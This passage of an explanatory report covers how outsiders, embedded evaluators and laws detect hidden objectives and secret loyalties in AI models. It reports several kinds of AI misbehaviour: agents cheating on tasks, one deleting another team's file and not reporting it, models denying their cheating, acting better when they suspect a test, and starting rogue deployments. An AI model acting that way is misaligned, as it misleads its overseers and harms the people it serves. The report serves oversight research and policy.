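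xAI soon gave much the same explanation. By July 13, it had added a note to the system prompt saying that this was not the policy it wanted and that it was working on a fix to the underlying model. On July 15, it announced another change to the prompt and published the details. The new line told Grok that its responses "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

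The controls give the company's account some support. A model with the objective of promoting Musk's views would have at least as much reason to search for them when a user asked for advice on what to think. In Willison's test, Grok searched for Musk's views when asked for its own opinion but surveyed both sides when asked for advice. But the test covered only a handful of runs of a system whose answers varied, and outsiders had little other evidence. xAI had not published a system card, the document in which developers usually describe a model's training and testing. Users might have seen the same searches if someone inside the company had trained Grok to defer to Musk.

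*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* apparently cites the Grok case in arguing that secret loyalties deserve study. xAI had not disclosed the influence on Grok, but Grok did nothing to conceal it. The models that Lamerton and Roger trained are much harder to detect because they have no search history that would expose them.

The visible searches made the discovery possible. The word "Israel" alone doesn't show that a model consulted anyone. If Grok had learned Musk's opinions in training and answered from memory, users would have had to find out Musk's position on many subjects and compare it with Grok's. If an unrelated model would agree with Musk on half of a set of yes-or-no questions and Grok agreed on 65%, users would need about 100 questions to distinguish those rates with reasonable confidence. They would then have to show that Grok was following Musk rather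 than the many other people who hold similar views.

For the same reason, users could not fully check the fix. They could confirm that the searches had stopped, but the model might still have leaned towards Musk's opinions without looking them up.

### Testing for a state's point of view

Outsiders who suspect a model has a political leaning, but have no clue like Grok's searches, need to put a fixed set of questions to that model and to others for comparison. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, published such a comparison in September 2025. It tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek against four American ones. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

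A ratio of four does not show whether a behaviour is common or rare. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that, on one of the datasets, DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading party talking points in 5% of its English responses and 12% of its Chinese ones. Most of its answers therefore did not repeat the talking points, even though the questions were chosen to test for them.

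The language of the question made a larger difference when CAISI later tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025, with an expanded set of questions. The model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. An auditor who worked only in English would have greatly underestimated how slanted the model was in Chinese.

This pattern resembles a backdoor because one feature of the input changes the model's behaviour, but it could arise without anyone planting it. Chinese-language text comes partly from a censored internet, and a model trained on it could absorb the slant. Moonshot might also have trained the model to avoid trouble with the authorities. CAISI's scores cannot distinguish between these explanations, but they support Banerjee and Aarne's view that repeated questions can expose systematic political bias.

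The evaluator's own position affects what its results can establish. CAISI tested DeepSeek under a presidential plan that directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and its announcement quoted the commerce secretary saying that "American AI dominates". The published comparison counts Chinese Communist Party narratives, so a model that repeated misleading American government narratives could still score perfectly. The result is good evidence about one kind of slant, but it does not rank the models by political neutrality.

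In *Hawkish AI?*, Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan tested DeepSeek's model on more than 400 invented international crises, modelled on a standard dataset of disputes between states. The model's preferences resembled those of models that earlier work had found prone to escalation. A tendency to escalate could harm a government that relied on the model for advice, but it does not show that the model is loyal to any state.

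Open weights make these tests harder for a developer to influence. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model and ran it on its own servers, so the developer could not see the questions or substitute a better-behaved model. CAISI also reproduced two of the developer's published scores to check that it had set up the model correctly. But customers of the company's online service may get different results, for instance because the company filters the answers.

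Neither that assessment nor CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro two months earlier reported a test of political narratives. The older scores may be out of date for the models people now use.

### Cheating rates on a public tracker

Public comparison works best for behaviour that an outsider can define precisely and test the same way on every model. Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on December 1, 2026. It publishes results from 17 sets of tests, including one that measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Gray Swan keeps the test items private to prevent developers from training on them, as has happened with many public benchmarks.

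*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a cheating test with 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with each variant run five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8% of runs. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%. Rates ranged from 8.0% to 19.5% for Google's Gemini 4 models and from 16.6% to 44.1% for four open-weight models. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

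The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to be due to chance, but many of the smaller gaps could be. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The scores also depend on which scenarios are used. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tie here but were far apart in peralice's honeypots. A low score may also partly reflect a model's ability to recognize a test.

The average can also hide a fault concentrated in one scenario. A model that cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4.0%, almost the same as Opus 5.5. Someone looking for a hidden objective would want to know which scenario it was and who benefited from the cheating. Faisal notes that Gray Swan publishes its data for each environment, so readers can at least begin to check.

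Even a cheating rate of 62.8% is not by itself evidence of a hidden objective. An agent that exploits a faulty grader usually does so to complete the task it was given, and a higher score is a goal that everyone can see. Training may simply have rewarded shortcuts.

In a July 2026 study, UK AISI tested five OpenAI and Anthropic models on hacking exercises, without telling any of them to cheat. It counted an action as cheating if it went outside the task's scope or broke an explicit rule, and used another model to find such actions in the transcripts. *最新安全评估报告：GPT、Claude五款模型集体作弊，GPT-5.4比例最高* (茄子, 2026) reports that the share of runs with a cheating attempt ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which made 67 attempts in 475 runs. The models searched the internet for answers, attacked systems outside the exercise and probed the testing software.

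Some models also denied cheating when asked, and reading their reasoning did not expose every case. A false denial is closer to concealment than the cheating itself, but AISI says that cheating does not imply a humanlike intention to deceive. To make a case for a hidden objective, an auditor would have to show that the cheating served some consistent end beyond the task, for example by varying who gained from it. A secretly loyal model could also top the ranking if none of Gray Swan's scenarios gave it a reason to cheat.

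Gray Swan has a possible conflict of interest because it sells private evaluations to AI developers. It pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on such conflicts. Outsiders can use its published data and methods to look for signs of favouritism, but they cannot rerun tests whose items are secret.

### Legal risk and the lack of a common channel

People who probe a product without the company's permission may face legal trouble. In Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021), the researcher Deb Raji says that outside auditors have uncovered much of the known harm from automated decisions but have no legal protection. By then, some companies had filed criminal complaints against such auditors under anti-hacking laws or sued to stop them from collecting data. Raji was writing before ChatGPT, about systems that rate teachers, recognize faces and decide on credit. A chatbot company's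 terms of use may also forbid attempts to get past its safeguards, so even a careful researcher can lose an account.

A safe harbour would reduce that risk. It protects researchers, through a company promise or by law, from being punished if they act in good faith and follow published rules, such as leaving other people's data alone and giving the company time to fix a fault before they publish it. To be useful, it has to stop the company from closing researchers' accounts as well as from suing them.

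Deciding whom to protect is difficult. Raji proposed an oversight board that would certify auditors and set standards, with a regulator such as the US Federal Trade Commission arranging access to company data. Certification would give companies some assurance that a tester is honest, and could give auditors access to records that ordinary users can't see. But it would not have protected the people who first noticed Grok's searches, because they were not professional auditors. A safe harbour for everyone would cover them, but would also give attackers a chance to pose as researchers.

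Raji also called for a national system for reporting incidents. Software security has common identifiers for flaws and organizations that pass reports to every affected supplier. AI has no shared channel that all the leading developers use. The users who caught Grok posted their findings on X, and publicity brought the findings to xAI's attention. A private report to one company may also leave others exposed. According to Durner, the attack with forged reasoning worked on OpenAI's o4-mini as well as on gpt-oss-20b. A flaw that affects more than one model could easily affect models from other companies too.

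Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* suggests what such a channel might receive. The project collects complaints about AI agents from public posts on sites such as GitHub and Hacker News, and has published 3,607 of them. A language model sorted them into overlapping categories. About 43% describe overeagerness and 17% destructive actions, such as deleting files. Only 15 (0.4%) are labeled "hidden backdoors".

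Nobody has verified these reports, and the 15 may not include a single real backdoor. A classifier that wrongly labelled 1 report in 200 as a backdoor would produce about 18 false positives. The small number doesn't show that backdoors are rare either, because users only report what they notice. They are likely to notice a deleted file, but not slightly slanted advice.

### What a crowd can add

A large crowd helps most when its members think of different things to try. Suppose each of 5,000 testers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of asking the question that exposes a hidden objective. If they choose their questions independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

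1 − 0.999^5000 ≈ 99.3%

If they all copy from the same 50 ideas, and each idea has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, the figure falls to

1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 4.9%

Real crowds fall somewhere between these extremes. People from different countries and professions will ask about politicians, companies and laws that a team in San Francisco has never heard of, and in languages it does not test. That local knowledge could matter more than skill in finding a loyalty to a minor politician. But even millions of varied attempts will almost certainly fail to hit on a randomly chosen secret phrase.

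Contests can waste this variety because they give everyone the same targets. In Gray Swan's contest of November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and produced 157,308 breaks. Only 1,179 of the participants broke anything, averaging about 133 breaks each. No small team could produce so many attacks, and Gray Swan can use the results to compare the models' defences. But a participant who spent a week checking whether a model favours one company's products would have had nothing to submit.

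Prizes and publicity also favour dramatic findings. A single screenshot of Grok searching for Musk's posts was enough to attract reporters. Demonstrating the slight preference for Russia's interests in one of the AuditBench models would take a long series of paired questions, and the result would be a difference between two percentages. Most contests and social networks offer little reward for that kind of work.

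TrojAI's public leaderboard avoided part of the problem by giving every team models whose faults the organizers knew. A contest on hidden objectives can do the same. At a weekend event in July 2026, Apart Research and a partner gave participants small models that were secretly loyal to principals unknown to the participants. One participant asked a model directly and got only denials, then gave it the same business and legal problems, changing only the company name. The participant reported that the model recommended strict scrutiny for one company and made excuses for the other. Organizers who know each model's hidden objective can confirm such a finding, and can include clean models to count false accusations.

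## Independent evaluators working inside AI companies

Until recently, professional evaluators often saw little more of a model than entrants in a public contest do. As late as November 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* defined third-party assessments as evaluations of leading models by outsiders. Developers typically provided a nearly finished version shortly before release, and evaluators tested it for as long as the schedule allowed.

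Evaluators working inside a company may not have enough time to learn much. Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version of OpenAI's Astra, and could read its chain of thought on two of them. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also expressed suspicion that it was being tested in 41–51% of samples. If Astra were as dishonest as Sol and behaved well only when it recognised a test, it would have had to recognise about 99.5% of the tests to bring the observed rate down to 0.17% (1 − 0.0017/0.36). It expressed suspicion only about half as often, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Apollo Research concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

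Longer tests of the finished model would solve only part of the problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a misaligned model could do serious harm inside the company long before release, for example by corrupting the training of its successor. The danger also depends on whether the company monitors every place where its models run and on how staff respond to alarms, and an outsider who can only reach the model through an interface can't see either of these. The essay's main example is an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose so early in development that tests of the final version could not have caught it.

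### What an insider can examine

Suppose an embedded evaluator, with access like an employee's, suspects that a coding agent works less carefully on safety research than on other projects. The evaluator could compare the agent's error rates on thousands of real tasks, then ask the engineers whether the safety tasks were simply harder. An outsider would have to build convincing imitations of both kinds of work.

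Insiders can also test early checkpoints, which Apollo Research argues may reveal scheming that the finished model has learned to hide. They can check logs of internal use for anything suspicious the model has already done, and talk to staff, who may remember a warning that nobody followed up.

The company's own employees could do all this, but Apollo Research doubts that they would do it thoroughly, because alignment teams are already rushed and a well-hidden objective causes no problem that customers complain about. Even a thorough internal investigation would rest on secret evidence that the public could not check. An outside evaluator can read that evidence and publish a conclusion without revealing it.

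### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give "ongoing, employee-like access" to embedded evaluators. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess training as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the plan immediately.

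Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun to receive this access. The six-person team has company hardware and office space. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that its members can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. METR publishes its risk assessments. Anthropic cannot veto them, though it can require narrow redactions.

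Anthropic also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face and others. Its other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access on September 12. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four assessors, each with a separate task. The table compares them with METR's team at Anthropic.

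| Evaluator and host | What the evaluator examines | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and safety practices | Risk assessments; Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert oversight | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Independent, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
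| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | One report, open to redaction, with no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internals of models during training | Findings as the work progresses; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Apollo Research has the broadest of the tasks at OpenAI. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will work inside the company for four months. If all six work full-time, that is about 4,100 hours, or 17 times what the blue team had in the sandbagging game. They will also have training data and records that the blue team lacked, though a leading company's training run produces far more material than anyone could read in that time.

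Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms on which Apollo Research can publish. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

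Suppose an engineer tells the assessors that managers ignored a warning about a model. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and the assessors find no document confirming it, they can report only that OpenAI declined and how that limits their conclusions. A reader would not know whether OpenAI was hiding a failure or protecting a trade secret.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of any of these agreements. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December checking how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Its staff can question a few models, read their raw chains of thought and study transcripts from earlier training runs. OpenAI approves the staff beforehand and decides any requests for more access, but Transluce will report publicly which requests it made and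 which OpenAI declined. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI pays for computing and provides devices and workspace.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limit. These models may be more capable than any the public can use, and they work on the company's own systems. If Transluce found signs of a hidden objective in one, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report, but not the public. The committee also hears disputes over access and redactions that lower levels of the company fail to settle.

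METR can set its own priorities within its chosen training run at OpenAI. It can question checkpoints, read the model's attempts at training tasks and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. A clean result would not rule out an objective that the model picked up in another run. OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.

Goodfire, which specialises in interpreting model internals, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and adds that OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The work may well improve OpenAI's models, but it is less clearly an outside check on the company.

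OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Such a delay is ordinary practice for a security hole that attackers could exploit. But if a released model secretly favours someone, customers will keep relying on its advice until they learn of the problem.

### Testing the developer's claims

An evaluator with broad access still has to decide what to look for. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or refute the developer's explicit safety claims. Both sides then know in advance what would count as a failure. If an evaluator instead searches freely and finds nothing, readers may not know which problems the search could have detected.

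Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence. They concern subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods that keep it or its successors aligned and under control:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
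3. The model never attempted it while the company was using the model internally.
4. The company would detect reasoning about subversion.

The team at OpenAI will investigate the same four questions. For the first stage, OpenAI has promised selected checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring records, records of how the company intervened in training, and conversations with researchers.

To see how an assessor might test the first claim, suppose a coding model earns a score for each task it completes in training, while a monitoring program watches for rule-breaking. The developer claims that training never made it worthwhile to disable the monitor. The assessor asks for the model's attempts at these tasks and their scores, then calculates for each kind of task

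D = average score with interference − average score without it

If D is positive, reinforcement learning tends to strengthen the interference. For example, if 40 of 1,000 attempts disabled the monitor and scored 0.9 on average, while the other 960 averaged 0.5, D is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. That would refute the claim for this kind of task, unless the developer discarded the 40 attempts before the model could learn from them. The assessor also needs to know how the developer filters attempts, a kind of technical detail that companies try to keep secret.

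Finding no interference would give the claim only limited support. If the assessor read 30,000 randomly chosen attempts and found none, the rule of three would put the rate below about 1 in 10,000. A run with 100 million attempts could still contain nearly 10,000 cases, and the model might have been rewarded in each of them. The bound also holds only if the assessor would recognise interference in the attempts they read. Comparing neighbouring checkpoints could direct the search to the parts of training where the model's behaviour changed most.

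The records of interventions are also relevant to the fourth claim, because Apollo Research's warning about repeated repairs applies to the chain of thought too. If an assessor found that engineers had often responded to alarming reasoning by adding examples of more acceptable reasoning, the assessor would have less reason to trust clean reasoning in the finished model.

All four claims are about whether the model subverts its developer. A model with a secret loyalty could satisfy them if it slanted its advice to customers but never interfered with the company's controls. To cover that case, a developer would have to make a further claim, for example that the model gives equally good advice whichever company or politician benefits. Assessors could test this with paired questions, but they would have to guess which names to use.

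### How the terms compare with the pledge

On September 18, soon after the companies' pledges, more than 100 people signed an open letter on the conditions that would make embedded evaluation credible. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and staff of METR and Transluce signed in a personal capacity. The letter has five minimum conditions:

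1. Evaluators are independent of the company and have full editorial control, and their pay never depends on what they find.
2. Each company embeds several organizations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and speak directly to the company's board. Redaction is limited in time and purpose.
4. The company cannot retaliate with lawsuits, and evaluators can count on their funding even if their findings are unflattering.
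5. Evaluators have access equal to that of the company's own highly privileged employees, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff.

OpenAI's programme does well on the second condition and meets part of the third, since Apollo Research and Transluce can explain their terms publicly and Transluce can go directly to the board's committee. But the ban on results about internal-only models seems broader than the letter allows, and the programme clearly does not meet the fifth condition. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

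NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, where staff discuss their work. Von Arx considers these conversations important because employees can point out what an evaluator has overlooked.

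OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list and seek formal statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the assessors have deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

Ahmad's description and the critics' complaint can both be true, because an assessor may have deep access to a few systems and none to the rest. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise of employee-like access. OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. That pledge is easier to meet than Altman's promise. Transluce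 and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

The short terms also don't meet the recommendations in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which calls for continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for raising urgent concerns. It recommends starting with the alignment of the models, the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, and the security controls and permissions that limit what those agents can do. An evaluator who leaves after six weeks cannot see whether the company keeps its monitors running or how the next training run changes the model.

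Even complete access would not guarantee a useful result, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) points out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a related argument from Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. An evaluator might read thousands of logs and report finding nothing of concern. To judge that report, readers would need to know how the evaluator chose the logs and whether the same method had found planted faults elsewhere. A company could help by secretly adding a few known faults to the records, as developers can do to test their data filters.

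### Secrecy and security

Companies have reasons for restricting access besides avoiding embarrassment. Anthropic says that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors, and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing resources and training. A competitor could also use raw chains of thought, if it had them in bulk, to train its own model.

Evaluators can also be targets. METR reported two security incidents earlier in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but a company that had sent it training data would still have had cause for concern.

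This is partly an argument for embedding, since evaluators who work on the company's machines do not need their own copies of the data. GovAI's researchers list stronger security controls as one advantage of embedding.

OpenAI restricts evaluators' conversations with staff and access to Slack more tightly than access to particular models, perhaps because conversations are harder to secure than data. But Apollo Research notes that chip factories handle a similar risk when they make competing customers' designs. Confidentiality agreements could let evaluators speak to any employee while still forbidding them to reveal technical secrets. OpenAI's restrictions may make employees reluctant to report a concern if the company will know they did.

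### How independent the evaluators are

Anthropic says its evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Apollo Research likewise bars people from evaluating organizations in which they have a financial interest. These rules address the most obvious conflicts of interest, but some critics worry more about friendships and shared workplaces.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with the rules for accountants, who would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. The essay also argues that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR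 has over it.

The last objection is the hardest to answer. Anthropic volunteered for this arrangement and could end it, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. METR could embarrass Anthropic by publicizing such a decision, but it could not force Anthropic to restore its access. More money can help with staffing, and METR said in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. The effect of social ties is harder to assess from outside. Reports that criticize a company show that its evaluators are willing to publish bad news, but readers cannot know whether the evaluators softened it.

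### What METR's reviews have concluded

METR reviewed companies' safety claims before it had a permanent team inside one. For its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, METR used internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees, and tried to indicate where its conclusions relied on them. All this evidence came from Anthropic. METR could check whether the documents and interviews agreed, but it had little chance of noticing a document that Anthropic left out. Evaluators with employee-like access can search for documents themselves.

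METR (2026) reports that an early trial of embedding evaluators, which tested Anthropic's monitoring from inside the company, found several new vulnerabilities, but that none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on sabotage risk for Claude Opus 4.6.

METR then studied Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI together. Its May 2026 report, described in 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, concluded that AI models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start "minimal rogue deployments". In such a deployment, a model runs without the company's permission in pursuit of its own goals, such as acquiring more computing power. This is closer to testing for hidden objectives than most evaluations come. However, it is easier to show that models could start a rogue deployment than to show that a particular model has a lasting aim that would lead it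 to do so.

In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic was using AI to significantly speed up the development of new models. According to NPR, the report raised concerns about how close companies are to having AI build more powerful AI on its own, and some people in the field are calling for new regulation.

### Whether companies act on the findings

Public concern does not necessarily lead a company to change a model or delay a release. Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* revisits a case in which the evaluators had advised a developer not to deploy a model. A later version schemed less often, though still more often than any of Anthropic's Sonnet models. Apollo Research remains unsure whether its advice was right or too cautious, and plans to make more specific recommendations in future. The case suggests that a developer can improve a model after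 a bad result, but establishing how much of the improvement was due to the evaluators would require internal records.

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) looks systematically for companies' public responses to evaluators' findings. Stephen Casper and colleagues collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports issued between March 2023 and August 2026. Of these, 179 concerned faults that met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard that the company attributed to the finding.

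Companies may have acted on some of the 86% of serious findings that were counted as having no response. A company that fixed a fault without announcing it, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154 faults, the true response rate would be about 57% instead of 14%. The study is better evidence that outsiders usually cannot tell what happened after an evaluation than that companies ignored the findings.

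Embedded evaluators could settle many of these cases, because they can retest the model and read the record of what the engineers changed. Their reports would need to list each earlier finding and whether the company had fixed it. If the finding was a hidden objective, the evaluators should also check whether the fix removed it, since further training may only have taught the model to conceal it.

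Governments responded to outside findings only a little more often than companies visibly did. Casper and colleagues documented some influence on policy for 40 of the 211 findings they tracked, and binding action in only one of those cases.

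## Disclosure and audit laws

A company can end an evaluation it agreed to voluntarily, but it cannot opt out of a law. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that cover the most powerful AI models. The US federal government also has a voluntary scheme for examining models before release.

An invented case helps show what these rules could uncover. A senior executive at a large American developer orders an engineer to plant a secret loyalty in a model, which then slants its advice towards the executive's interests. Customers in all these places use the model. Only the executive and the engineer know about the loyalty, and no incident has occurred yet.

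### What developers must disclose

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts most of the duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their risk assessments and describes the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill "very light-touch" and much narrower than the one the governor vetoed in 2024.

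New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use nearly the same definitions. The Illinois act also requires an annual independent audit. New York's legislators dropped a third-party audit and whistleblower protections from their final version, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Dougherty (2026) reports that lawmakers estimate the three states make up roughly 40% of the US AI market, so together their laws may work much like a national standard.

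The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models offered in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Its duties for these models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. A package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028 but, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), did not move the date for general-purpose models. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Under the code, developers of the most powerful models should report each model's risks to the Commission's AI Office and usually bring in independent evaluators.

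| Rules | Who must act | What the public sees | What only the authorities see | Who audits, and against what | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | Framework; transparency reports | Incident reports within 15 days; summaries of risks from internal use | Nobody | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | As in California | As in California | Incident reports within 72 hours; summaries as in California; a statement of ownership | Nobody | $1 million, then $3 million |
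| Illinois SB 315 (ownership statement from 2027, framework and audit from 2028) | As in California | As in California, plus a redacted audit report | As in New York | A firm the developer hires, against the law's framework section | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act (enforceable since August 2, 2026) | Providers of general-purpose models | A summary of the training content | Technical documents; serious incidents | The AI Office or outside experts can evaluate a model, against the Act | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
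| US federal scheme (since June 2026) | Developers that volunteer | Nothing known | The model itself, up to 30 days before release | The government, against an unpublished standard | None known |

The state penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of any large developer's annual revenue. The original version of New York's RAISE Act allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The EU's maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million.

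### Why nobody would have to report the loyalty

The state laws require developers to report critical safety incidents, which they define in four ways:

1. Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without authorization, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk causes actual harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

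The first three require harm, so the tampering in the invented case isn't reportable under them. It may not count as unauthorized either, if the executive has authority to approve changes to the model.

The fourth definition requires no injury and comes closest to describing a hidden objective, but a model that gives slanted advice may never need to interfere with the company's monitoring. The definition also excludes deception that appears in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", so developers don't have to file a report after every successful red-teaming exercise. But they also wouldn't have to report an incident if an auditor exposed the loyalty in a test, and the public might learn of it only from the developer's own summary of its risk assessments.

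Those assessments concern catastrophic risk, which the laws define as a material risk of contributing, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A loyalty that would lead the model to help the executive seize power might qualify, but one that steers customers towards the executive's investments almost certainly would not. The laws also exclude risks from lawful activity of the federal government, which could matter if the principal were a government official.

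Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries will not cover hidden loyalties if nobody at the company has looked for them.

The laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or a company's compliance with its framework. In the invented case, the company might state that nobody had tampered with its models. The employees who wrote the statement would believe it, and the laws exempt reasonable statements made in good faith. A court might have to decide whether the executive's knowledge counts as the company's. The ban could help punish the company after someone discovered the loyalty, but it provides no new way to discover it.

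The ownership statements in New York and Illinois could help a little. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the previous five years. An investigator could add these names to a list of possible principals and test how the model treats each one. The statements would not have to name an executive with a smaller stake.

### Compliance audits and model investigations

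Cooley (2026) describes the Illinois law as part of a shift from asking companies to document how they manage risk to asking them to show that their procedures work. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the law's framework section, which requires, among other things, that the developer follow its own framework.

The auditor must have experience with experts in frontier model safety. Neither side can have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result. The developer must provide all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents, though it can require the auditor to read them on its premises without taking notes. In the audit report, the auditor states whether the company has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and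 assesses its internal controls. The developer must publish the report with redactions within 30 days of receiving it, and the state's copy is also redacted.

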